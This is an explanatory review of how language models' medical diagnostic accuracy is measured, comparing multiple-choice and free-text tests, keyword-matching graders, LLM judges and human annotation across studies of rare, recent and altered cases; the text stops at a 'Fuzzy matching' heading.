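# Grading language models on unfamiliar medical diagnoses: keyword matching, human annotation and measured accuracy

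## What is measured when a language model is asked for a diagnosis?

Tests of diagnostic accuracy give a language model a written description of a patient and count how often the model names the right disease. A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict which words are likely to come next. It answers a question by adding one word or piece of a word at a time. To make a diagnosis, it uses only the patterns it learned in training and the case text, which usually gives the patient's age, complaints, history, examination findings and test results. *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a review of several hundred such studies, defines the task as identifying which disease explains the patient's symptoms and signs.

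Counting the correct diagnoses is simple arithmetic, but a person or program must first judge, for each case, whether the model's answer names the same disease as the answer key.

### Answers with and without options

The most widely used tests take their questions from medical examinations. In MedQA, which comes from the United States licensing examination, the model reads a short case and picks one of four options. Grading takes no medical knowledge, since a program only compares the chosen letter with the key. A free-text test gives the same kind of case without options, and the model has to write the diagnosis in its own words. Options make the test easier because they always include the right answer, and blind guessing among four gets about a quarter of the questions right.

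*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on the same 2,576 examination questions with and without answer options. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them, and individual models lost between roughly 24 and 40 percentage points. Some of those questions asked for a treatment or a single fact. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,035 cases, all diagnostic, and found a smaller drop across seven models, from 76.9% to 57.0%. Removing the options also changed how the models ranked. On the 600 MedQA cases in that set, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored higher than Google's medical model MedGemma-27B with the options (85.8% to 75.3%) but lower without them (58.3% to 64.2%).

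Missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop. In both studies, another language model graded the free-text answers, so its mistakes also affect the lower score. Multiple-choice answers are graded by comparing letters with a key, which leaves little room for error.

### From case text to grade

A doctor who is unsure draws up a differential diagnosis: a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, often with the likeliest first. Many free-text tests ask a model for the same thing. The reference diagnosis is the one that the test treats as right, and top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ranks it first. Top-k accuracy is more generous. If r is the position of the reference diagnosis in the model's list, then

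top-k accuracy = (number of cases with r ≤ k) / (number of all cases),

which can only stay level or rise as k grows. Hirosawa and colleagues, in one of the 30 studies that Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a set of 52 internal-medicine cases. Its accuracy was 60% for the first entry, 81% for the first five and 83% for the first ten.

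In an invented case, a 52-year-old man has had nosebleeds and sinus pain for two months, has lost weight and now coughs up blood. His urine contains blood and protein, and a chest scan shows several nodules, some of them hollow. Instructed to list the three most likely diagnoses, the model answers tuberculosis, Wegener's granulomatosis and lung cancer, in that order. The reference diagnosis, confirmed by biopsy, is granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels.

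The case is a miss for top-1 accuracy because tuberculosis came first. For top-3 accuracy, the result depends on the grader, because Wegener's granulomatosis is an older name for the reference diagnosis. A keyword-matching grader is a program that accepts an answer when its characters or words match the reference diagnosis or a listed synonym. If it requires the full name and its synonym list lacks the old one, it marks a correct answer wrong (a false rejection). *EarlyDx* (2026), a test built on emergency-department records, avoids exact matching for this reason and gives the example of "CAD" and "coronary artery disease". Human annotators, usually clinicians, label each answer right or wrong, and most would recognise the old name. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to compare the answer with the reference diagnosis, would probably accept the old name too.

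Graders also sometimes mark a wrong diagnosis as correct, which is called a false acceptance. If the reference diagnosis is "granulomatosis with polyangiitis" and the model answers "eosinophilic granulomatosis with polyangiitis", a program that searches the answer for the reference diagnosis will find every word of it and accept a different disease. Two clinicians might disagree about whether to accept "ANCA-associated vasculitis", the family of diseases that includes the reference diagnosis, unless a rubric (written criteria for each score) specifies whether the family name is close enough.

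LLM judges were still uncommon in mid-2024. Zhou and colleagues found them in 5.1% of evaluations, human assessment in 28.1% and automated measures in 66.8%. By 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal, Fang and colleagues, and *EarlyDx* all relied on an LLM judge.

Measured accuracy depends on the model, the case, the reference diagnosis and the grader. Fang and colleagues graded free-text answers with a single procedure, and accuracy still varied widely by model and by case. On 100 dermatology cases from public teaching material, GPT-5-mini got 75.0% right and the much smaller Qwen3-4B got 25.0%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy ranged from 84.8% on cases written by dermatologists to 50.8% on questions from an exam-practice bank.

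Reference answers can also be wrong. *ClinicalBench* (2026), which tests question answering over hospital records, compared a keyword grader with a physician and found that 63% of the grader's false rejections came from errors in the reference answers.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) examines how much a score depends on the grader by comparing the scores given by language models with those given by physicians. On the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series of difficult teaching cases, physicians gave a mean score of 88% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 71%. On emergency cases from a Boston hospital, physicians gave a mean of 74% and Claude gave 82%. Replacing physicians with Claude as the grader could therefore lower the score on one set of cases and raise it on another, even if the answers stayed the same.

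### Four meanings of "out-of-distribution"

An out-of-distribution case differs from a model's training data. The label is of little use unless researchers specify how the case differs, and tests of language models on medical cases use at least four kinds of difference.

A case may be unfamiliar to a model because of its date. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, so a case that first appeared later is unlikely to be in that data. Using late cases guards against contamination, the presence of test cases or their answers in the training data, which can turn a test of diagnosis into a test of recall. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) built multiple-choice questions from case reports that journals published in the first half of 2025. In its pilot comparison of publication dates, GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff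 and nearly 10 points lower on cases from after it. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online communities where verified physicians reply. Late cases lose this protection over time, because a report from early 2025 may well be in the training data of a model released in late 2026. A new report can also describe a disease that is already well known.

A case's rarity is separate from its date. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.*, which medical teachers have used to train students to recognise rare diseases. The models got between 16.5% and 38.6% of the cases right.

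A case can also come from an unfamiliar source or setting. Published case reports present findings already selected as relevant, whereas the notes hospital staff write during care contain many details irrelevant to the diagnosis. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tests rare-disease diagnosis on hospital notes from 145 patients. It matches the diseases in the notes to Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, because many of them have no direct counterpart in the standard ICD diagnosis codes. Current models did poorly, but the results do not show whether the rarity of the diseases or the unusual source of the cases was responsible.

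Finally, researchers alter cases on purpose. If the invented case had no blood or protein in the urine and included a sputum test positive for the tuberculosis bacterium, most of the text would stay the same, but the right answer would be tuberculosis. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to produce 5,383 pairs of original and altered cases across 49 diseases. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% of those valid. For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), a three-member medical team wrote 217 pairs by hand, all in maternal and child health.

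Both studies report a "bias trap rate", which is the share of altered cases the model failed among pairs whose original case it got right. The two rates are not quite comparable, because Chen and colleagues count a failure only when the model repeats the original diagnosis, while Adewuyi and colleagues' formula counts any wrong answer.

Researchers can alter a multiple-choice test by changing the answer options but not the patient's case. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses 68 MedQA questions in which "None of the other answers" replaces the correct option. A model that has only learned to associate a case with its usual answer can no longer choose that answer.

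### Hard for doctors, familiar to a model

None of these meanings is the same as difficulty for a doctor. Doctors struggle with a case when they have seldom met the disease or when the findings mislead them. A model's familiarity with a disease depends on the text in its training data, and journals print unusual cases because they are unusual. A disease that most doctors never see may therefore have hundreds of published reports. For example, the conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine* challenge specialists, but the journal prints the diagnosis along with the case. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) draws on 7,102 of these conferences, the oldest from 1923.

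Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they test for familiar questions indirectly. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. Free-text accuracy was on average 14.5 points higher on questions a model could reconstruct than on the rest, about twice the 7.4-point difference in multiple choice. Removing the answer options therefore does not remove the advantage of a familiar question.

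It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from memory. A model may be able to infer a question from a distinctive set of options, and easy questions may be easier both to rebuild and to answer. Every model gave most of its correct multiple-choice answers on questions it could not rebuild. Models can also fail on cases that are already public. *House M.D.* had been off the air for more than a decade when Gupta and colleagues ran their test, and the best model still missed about six cases in ten.

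### Why GPT-4 scored both 25% and 97.8%

Differences of this kind explain much of the spread in the 2025 meta-analysis by Shan and colleagues, which covers 30 studies comparing 19 language models with clinicians on 4,762 cases. For the best model in each study, accuracy on the primary diagnosis, which corresponds to top-1 accuracy, ranged from 25% to 97.8%. Both extremes are 2023 results for GPT-4, so they don't show what current models can do. Comparing them is still useful because almost everything except the model's name differs between the two studies.

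The 25% comes from Pillai and Pillai, who used 40 published case reports of two rare inflammatory diseases, familial Mediterranean fever and deficiency of the interleukin-1 receptor antagonist. Extending the list to ten entries raised GPT-4's accuracy to 47.5%. The 97.8% comes from *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2023), which used 45 short descriptions of typical illnesses, a third of them suitable for self-care. In one, a 14-year-old boy has vomiting and diarrhoea after eating undercooked chicken, and the reference diagnosis is salmonella infection. The descriptions came from earlier publications, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

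Two emergency physicians graded the answers for Ito and colleagues, and a third settled disagreements. Their rule allowed "pneumonia" where the reference diagnosis was a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, because pneumonia is a major cause of such flare-ups and the treatment might not differ much. It did not allow "acute gastroenteritis" for haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a complication that can be fatal if missed. With only 45 cases, each such ruling changes the measured accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

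The clinicians' results differed in the same direction as the model's. The internist in the study by Pillai and Pillai got 47.5% right, while the three physicians in the study by Ito and colleagues reached 91.1% by consensus. Much of the gap between 25% and 97.8% therefore reflects the difficulty of the cases, and both figures are hard to interpret without a description of the cases and the grading rule.

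The other studies in the meta-analysis varied as widely. Some took the reference diagnosis from the patient's record or the case report, others from the people who wrote the case or from a specialist's opinion. Shan and colleagues rated 20 of the 30 at high risk of bias, mainly because the diagnoses were already known when the tests were run. When they pooled the 18 studies that reported primary-diagnosis accuracy, clinicians were more accurate overall, but the I² statistic, which estimates the share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 77%.

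## How much accuracy do models lose on unfamiliar cases?

Reported losses on unfamiliar cases range from nothing to about 40 percentage points. The loss is a model's accuracy on familiar cases minus its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, so low scores alone, such as those on the *House M.D.* cases, do not show a loss. Some researchers alter a question and compare a model's answers to two versions of the same case. Studies of date, rarity or source have to compare different patients, so the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

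### Cases from after the knowledge cutoff

Yan and colleagues tested 38 models on LiveMedBench, whose 2,756 cases come from four online medical communities. All the cases date from 2023 or later, 1,568 in English and 1,188 in Chinese. The model reads a patient's account and question and writes its advice, which may or may not include a diagnosis. Another language model then checks the advice against criteria written for that case, about six on average. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, and a negative weight marks an error that costs points. The score for a case is

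score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights),

with negative results counted as zero. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. That figure is the share of available credit, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Only about half the criteria concern accuracy, and an answer that names the right disease can still lose credit for leaving out advice or explaining it badly.

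Yan and colleagues measured the effect of case date by scoring each model separately on cases from after its knowledge cutoff, or after its release if the developer had not disclosed a cutoff. On these later cases, 32 of the 38 models (84%) scored lower than on the full set. The differences were small, with the largest being 3.99 points for Kimi-K2.

Comparing late cases with the full set hides part of the difference, because the full set includes the late cases. If a share p of all cases is late, then

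early score − late score = (full-set score − late score) / (1 − p).

If half the cases were late for Kimi-K2, for example, its score would have been about 8 points lower on late cases than on early ones.

Yan and colleagues also ran six models on cases from January 2026, with and without retrieved medical literature. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% on the full set, 36.8% on the January cases and 37.2% on those cases with retrieval. The much smaller Qwen3-14B scored 15.5%, 8.7% and 15.5%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models lacked recent knowledge, but they did not test retrieval on the older cases, where the extra text might have helped just as much. Their error analysis also suggests another explanation. Among the 100 lowest-scoring answers of each leading model, they attribute at most about 8% to gaps in knowledge and 35–48% to a failure to apply knowledge to the particular patient.

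For LiveClin, Wang and colleagues tested 26 models on 1,407 case reports, each with three to six multiple-choice questions that follow the patient from first examination to later treatment. Each question has ten options, and a case counts as correct only if the model answers all its questions correctly. The best model, OpenAI's o3, got 35.7% of the cases right.

LiveClin counts a case as correct only if the model answers every question in it correctly, which makes small differences in accuracy look large. Cases have 4.69 questions on average. If a model's errors were independent, a fall from 45% to 35% of cases correct would correspond to a fall from about 84% to about 80% of questions correct.

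GPT-5's drop of nearly 10 points from 45.0% came in the LiveClin pilot, not this main test. For the pilot, Wang and colleagues drew 200 sets of questions from each half-year between early 2023 and early 2025, and left out the physician check used in the main test. With samples of this size, the difference between two periods has a 95% margin of error of nearly 10 points. The 45.0% was also GPT-5's highest score on cases from before its cutoff, so the drop looks larger than it would if average scores were compared.

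Other models in the pilot showed a similar pattern, so bad luck in one model's answers is a less likely explanation. But all the models answered the same questions, and an unusually hard set would have lowered all their scores together. Wang and colleagues' later monthly checks show scores moving together on a small scale. All nine models scored 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on reports from July 2025 than on those from the first half of the year, and all nine fell below their first-half scores in August.

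Models' accuracy may not drop suddenly at their training cutoffs. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between versions of a clinical guideline. The options are the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The current guidelines date from 2008 to 2026. Accuracy was lower for newer guidelines, falling roughly in a straight line by year, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidelines appear less often in training text than older ones, which other authors have had years to cite.

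A gradual decline can look like a cutoff effect when researchers compare only two averages. Suppose accuracy falls steadily by 2 points a year. Average accuracy would then be 4 points higher on cases from the three years before a cutoff than on cases from the year after it, about the same as Kimi-K2's difference on LiveMedBench.

Models can also be less accurate on older knowledge. When Guan and colleagues asked what a superseded guideline had recommended, the models were 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. The questions concerned recommendations rather than diagnoses, so the size of the decline may be different on diagnostic tests.

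Some strong models score so high on medical examinations that their accuracy can't have dropped much on newer questions. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examinations of 2019 and 2025. These scores combine the two years. If each year supplied about half the questions and all of GPT-5's errors were in the 2025 examination, its accuracy on that examination would still have been about 93%. However, examination questions mostly test established knowledge, which may change little in six years.

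### Rare diseases and hospital records

Physicians working with Wang and colleagues labelled 1,181 of the LiveClin cases as rare and 226 as not rare. The strongest models did slightly better on the rare cases. GPT-5 got 35.7% of them right and 35.1% of the others, and o3 got 36.0% and 34.1%. Many weaker models scored a few points lower on the rare cases. MedGemma-27B, for example, got 14.8% of them right and 20.0% of the others. Journals usually publish cases of common diseases because something about the patient was unusual, so these results compare rare diseases with odd forms of common ones and provide little evidence about how accuracy differs between a rare disease and an ordinary case of pneumonia.

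In *RareDxR1*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) could measure familiarity more directly because they trained the model themselves. They trained a fairly small model on 20,901 rare-disease cases from the RareArena collection, tested it on 1,025 others, and grouped the test cases by how often the same disease appeared in the training cases. For comparison, they also tested the much larger DeepSeek-R1 without training it on RareArena. A program graded the free-text diagnoses, accepting the reference name or a synonym from a list built from three medical catalogues.

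| Training cases with the same disease | Test cases | RareDxR1 top-1 | RareDxR1 top-10 | DeepSeek-R1 top-1 | DeepSeek-R1 top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 28.9% | 50.0% | 19.2% | 28.9% |
| 1 to 18 | 544 | 43.4% | 67.5% | 41.0% | 56.6% |
| 19 or more | 429 | 69.2% | 88.3% | 51.3% | 65.7% |

RareDxR1's top-1 accuracy was 40 points lower on diseases without a training case than on the most frequent ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which did not have RareDxR1's training, fell by 32 points across the same groups. The falls in top-10 accuracy were almost equal, at 38 points for RareDxR1 and 37 for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the loss must therefore have a cause that affected both models. The diseases may be harder to recognise, general training text may contain less about them, or the grader may reject more correct answers when a disease has an unusual name.

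On the unseen diseases, RareDxR1's top diagnosis was correct in 15 cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 10. Jiang and colleagues conclude that RareDxR1 had learned a general method of diagnosis, but the difference is only five cases. "Unseen" here means that the training set had no patients with the disease, but Jiang and colleagues had separately trained the model on questions and answers about rare diseases, drawn from medical databases and literature, which may have covered many of the same conditions.

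Jiang and colleagues tested their model on 590 cases from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records that they had not used in training. The better of their two versions fell from 55.5% top-1 accuracy on RareArena to 49.0% on the hospital cases. But four of the eight models that they tested without training scored higher on the hospital cases than on RareArena. Baichuan-M1 rose from 31.9% to 45.4%, while GPT-4o fell from 41.7% to 29.2%.

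The gain from training is a better measure of how well the learning transferred than the 6.5-point fall in accuracy. Before training, the underlying model, Qwen3-14B, scored 32.7% on RareArena and 40.3% on MIMIC-IV. Training added 22.8 points on RareArena, whose cases are like those in the training set, and 8.6 points on MIMIC-IV's hospital records. By this measure, a little over a third of the improvement carried over to the hospital records.

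### Altered questions

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in August 2025, tested six models on 68 MedQA questions, each in its original form and in an altered version whose correct answer was "None of the other answers". The researchers had altered 100 questions this way, and a clinician confirmed that the new answer was correct in these 68. They instructed the models to reason step by step on both versions.

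| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.7% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.7% | 38.2 |

These losses cannot be explained by harder patients, since the patients are the same, or by how a grader handles disease names, since the models chose from fixed options. The researchers interpret the losses as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which their developers trained to work through a problem at length before answering, lost much less than the others. The estimates are rough because there were only 68 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

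The alteration also changes the task. An examination question usually asks for the best option, which a model can find by ranking them. To choose "none", it must decide that every remaining option is wrong, including any that are second best. This was not clear-cut for the clinician either, who did not confirm the new answer in 32 of the 100 questions. Some models may also avoid "none" regardless of the medical details. A fairer test would add questions in which "none" is a wrong option, to show whether a model chooses it for medical reasons.

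In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on professional examinations for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff. One small medical model, MediPhi, scored 3.8 points higher on altered versions of the Polish questions than on the originals. Lasik and colleagues traced the gain to the model's tendency to choose "none of the answers is correct".

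The researchers altered about 26,000 questions in four ways. One was the same "none" substitution. Another replaced answers such as "statements 1 and 3 are true" with a request to list every true statement, and a similar change asked the model to select all the correct options. The last removed the options. Averaged over the alterations that kept a fixed answer key, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77.3% to 47.0%. The drop was 28.5 points on the English examinations and 31.0 on the Polish ones.

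Part of that loss comes from stricter scoring. A model that guesses among five options is right 20% of the time. If it must instead pick out every true statement from a list of five, and at least one is true, there are 31 possible answers, so a guess is right about 3% of the time. A model with partial knowledge also scores lower. If it judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in only 59% of questions.

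The wording of the instructions can matter just as much. Lasik and colleagues simplified the instructions from an earlier study and, where possible, restricted the models to valid answer symbols. These changes raised Meditron3-70B's accuracy on the unaltered questions from 16.8% to 55.8%. Presumably the model could already answer many of those questions but did not give its answers in the form the scoring program required.

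Lasik and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade answers to questions without options. Under this grading, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1%, higher than its average on the altered questions with a fixed key. The two sets contain different questions, so the higher score does not show that free-text questions are easier.

Six medical experts graded a sample of the free-text answers from four models. After Lasik and colleagues removed unclear questions and one expert whose grades were outliers, 743 answers remained. The experts accepted 220 of them and the judge accepted 270. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.649. These figures imply that the judge and the experts agreed on about 84% of the answers. If the experts were right, the judge wrongly accepted about 83 answers and wrongly rejected about 33.

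On this sample the judge overstated accuracy by nearly 7 points (36.3% against 29.6%), which makes the loss from removing the options look smaller than it was. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found several recurring causes, including answers less specific than the reference, mistakes in unnecessary extra text, and medical terms that do not exist in Polish.

### Questions about an organ that does not exist

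Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of matching disease names, but a model can score well on them without knowing the subject. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Glianorex, an organ the researchers invented. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded this into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions, which the researchers used in English and French.

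The tested models averaged 63.8%, although none had access to the textbooks and no real medical text could have taught them the answers. Two physicians, who also had not read the textbooks, each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact scores are out of date. A 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the full question and 46.5% with only the answer options.

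Griot and colleagues examined some of DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning. The model favoured answers that were specific or sounded like typical examination answers, applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones, and sometimes made up facts about the organ. The questions may also have been unusually easy to guess, because language models wrote them and other language models may recognise how a model phrases a correct answer. Using two different models to write the questions only partly reduces that risk.

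Multiple-choice tests can therefore understate how much knowledge a model lacks on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and gets a share g of the rest right by guessing or from clues. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × g.

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. If it guesses blindly among four options when it doesn't know the answer (g = 0.25), the share of questions it knows (k) has fallen from 80% to 67%. If g is 0.64, as in the Glianorex test, k has fallen from 58% to 31%. Options written by human examiners may give away less, but g is probably above 0.25 on most such tests. Replacing the right answer with "none" removes much of the help the options give, because it also removes the clues in that answer's wording.

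### Does a fall in accuracy mean that a model cannot generalise?

Several other causes can produce the same fall, and each test leaves different ones open.

| Test | How answers were scored | Could errors in matching free-text answers affect the result? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMedBench | Language model with criteria | Yes | Harder cases, changed knowledge, lost contamination |
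| LiveClin pilot | Ten options | No | Harder cases, changed knowledge, lost contamination |
| TempoMed-Bench | Five options | No | Fewer mentions of new guidelines in training text |
| RareDxR1 | Synonym list | Yes | Harder diseases |
| "None of the other answers" | Four options | No | Avoidance of "none", harder task |
| Polish examinations, fixed key | Exact match with the key | No | Stricter scoring, answer format |
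| Polish examinations, free text | LLM judge | Yes | Loss of clues from the options |

A model's accuracy can fall on new cases because it has not memorised their answers, which is easy to mistake for a failure to generalise. A model that can diagnose 35% of new cases and has also memorised the answers to 15% of the old ones would score about 45% on the old cases (15% from memory, plus 35% of the remaining 85%) and 35% on the new ones. These scores are close to GPT-5's in the LiveClin pilot, but the hypothetical model is equally good at diagnosis in both periods, and memorisation inflated its old score. In LiveClin the effect would have to be less direct, because Wang and colleagues generated new questions, and a model could have memorised only the case reports behind them.

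Lasik and colleagues checked the Polish examinations of 2015, 2020 and 2026 for contamination, using a quiz designed to detect whether a model has already seen a question. They found limited signs of it. If exposure in training had produced these signs, they should have been weaker for 2026, but they were not consistently weaker. For Qwen3.5-35B, the estimated share of contaminated questions was about 9% in 2015 and 10% in 2026. Memorised questions are therefore unlikely to explain losses of 30 points, although the quiz did not test whether the models had seen the answers.

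Errors caused by changes in medical knowledge are easier to identify. On TempoMed-Bench, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the superseded one 15.1% and an otherwise wrong answer 2.9%, so most of its wrong choices had once been right. A model that makes such errors lacks current information, which is a different fault from being unable to reason about a new patient. Supplying the information does not always help. When Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to two systems that search the medical literature, its accuracy rose by 5.6 points with one and fell by 3.2 with the other.

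When the familiar and unfamiliar cases come from different patients, the most difficult explanation to rule out for a drop in accuracy is that the unfamiliar cases are harder. DeepSeek-R1's results helped with this because they showed how much accuracy fell without RareDxR1's training. Tests by date could make a similar comparison between two models with different training cutoffs. Cases published between the two cutoffs would be new to the model with the earlier cutoff and possibly familiar to the other. If only the model with the earlier cutoff did worse on them, the difficulty of the cases could not be the reason.

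A grader can also make accuracy appear to fall if it makes more mistakes on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. RareDxR1 is the most vulnerable to this, because a list of synonyms may be less complete for a disease that few doctors have described. The grader would then reject correct answers most often for the rarest diseases, which would lower the scores of both RareDxR1 and DeepSeek-R1, and both scores did fall in the test. But grading cannot fully explain the lower scores on unfamiliar material, because six models lost between 9 and 38 points on the fixed-option "none" questions, which have no free text to grade.

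## How does a keyword-matching grader decide, and where does it go wrong?

A keyword-matching grader has no medical information beyond the lists of names its designers supply. A typical program cleans up the model's answer and the reference diagnosis, then checks whether they are identical, whether one contains the other, whether a list gives them as synonyms, and whether their spellings are similar. An answer usually counts as correct if it passes any of these checks, so adding a check can raise measured accuracy but never lower it.

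In *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026), a compressed version of the model Qwen3.5-9B listed possible diagnoses for 500 uncommon cases from published case reports. Singh scored the same set of answers by several rules.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The two names are identical | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| The names share enough significant words | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| A language model's numerical representations of the names are close | 41.8% | 75.2% |

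No clinician graded these answers, so the true accuracy is unknown. It could lie between these figures, or above them if even the loosest rule rejected many correct answers.

### Clean-up and exact match

To remove differences that have no medical meaning, the program usually converts both names to lower case and deletes punctuation and extra spaces. Some programs also delete words. *VeriSim* (2026), which tests models in simulated conversations with patients, removes the qualifiers "probable", "suspected" and "rule out" before comparing diagnoses. In a doctor's notes, "rule out pneumonia" usually means that pneumonia is possible and still needs testing, so counting it as a diagnosis is generous but defensible. If a model uses "rule out" for a disease it has already excluded, deleting the phrase reverses the meaning.

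An exact match requires the cleaned-up names to be identical. This rule almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects every correct answer that uses different words. How often that happens depends on the reference diagnoses. In *VeriSim*, whose reference diagnoses include common conditions with short names such as panic attack, the 2024 model Qwen-2.5-72B had an accuracy of 79.1% under exact matching. Adding diagnosis codes and synonyms raised it by only 5.4 percentage points.

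The reference diagnosis in a case report is often a long phrase that includes a cause or a site, which a model is unlikely to reproduce word for word. Singh also tested 250 cases whose reference diagnosis was a standard name in a disease catalogue. Exact top-5 accuracy on these cases was 14.0%, about twice the 6.6% in the random sample. By the loosest rule, the two groups were almost equal, at 73.6% and 75.2%, so the difference in exact matches probably comes from how the reference diagnoses were worded rather than from how well the model did.

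### Substring match

A substring match looks for one name inside the other. Anthropic's developer guidance includes a simple version that checks whether a key phrase occurs in the model's output. A program can search in either direction, and the direction affects which mistakes it makes.

A grader that searches the answer for the reference diagnosis can accept extra words, such as "acute bacterial meningitis" when the reference is "bacterial meningitis". But it also accepts any other sentence that contains the name. If the reference is "pneumonia", it accepts "there is no evidence of pneumonia", or an answer that mentions pneumonia only as part of the patient's history. A model can also pass by naming ten diseases when the question asked for one.

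*MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test built around medical consultations, uses a language model as its grader and instructs it to reject "PE ruled out", "no meningitis" and "history of asthma" as diagnoses of those diseases. If an answer names several diseases, the correct one must be the main or final diagnosis. A keyword grader can imitate part of this by rejecting any match that follows "no" or "without", but it would then wrongly reject "there is no doubt that this is pneumonia".

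Checking whether the model's answer appears in the reference diagnosis helps when the reference is longer than necessary. "Lupus" passes for "systemic lupus erythematosus", which most doctors would probably allow. But "fever" also passes for "familial Mediterranean fever", and "anaemia" for "sickle cell anaemia", although a fever is only a symptom and anaemia has many causes. Over-general answers pass most easily in this direction because shorter answers are more likely to appear in the reference. A program that searches in both directions can make both kinds of mistake.

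Abbreviations cause errors whether or not the program accepts them. If "MI" is missing from the accepted names for myocardial infarction, the program rejects a correct answer that uses it. Adding "MI" creates false matches if the program searches for those letters anywhere, because they also occur in "anaemia". Similarly, "ALS", short for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, occurs in "also". Requiring a whole word or a minimum number of characters prevents these false matches, but some abbreviations have more than one meaning. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

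### Synonym lists and diagnosis codes

The program needs a list of synonyms to match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", because comparing their spellings can't show that they mean the same thing. Many researchers use the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large catalogue that groups different names for the same medical concept. Others convert each name to a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and compare the codes. In *VeriSim*, "heart attack", "MI" and "myocardial infarction" all become I21, so they count as one answer.

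*VeriSim* compares only the first three characters of an ICD code, which can cover several related diseases. Clinical evaluators checked 100 of its comparisons and disagreed with four. In those four, the model had named a related disease from the same category.

Coverage is a bigger problem for rare or very specific diagnoses. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested whether models abandon a diagnosis when a patient objects. This required deciding whether a model's diagnoses before and after the objection were the same disease, which is the same matching problem as grading. On MedQA cases, UMLS could settle 81–92% of the comparisons for eight of the nine models. On DiagnosisArena, which uses more specific disease names, it settled 31–80%.

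One name without an entry was "Pyogenic hepatic abscesses due to Fusobacterium species", a bacterial infection of the liver. A program that falls back on comparing the text would treat "Fusobacterium pyogenic hepatic abscesses" as a different disease. The researchers calculated that this would have raised the measured share of changed diagnoses by 22.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on DiagnosisArena, but changed it by at most 2.6 points for the other models on either test. The same incomplete list can therefore affect one model far more than another, perhaps because models word diagnoses differently.

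Researchers also have to decide what happens when a name has no code. In *MedReaMM* (2026), a test that includes images, the program first looks up the best match in the World Health Organization's coding service and then tries a looser search. If both fail, the diagnosis counts as unmatched, so a correct answer can fail because the service found no match for its wording.

### Fuzzy matching

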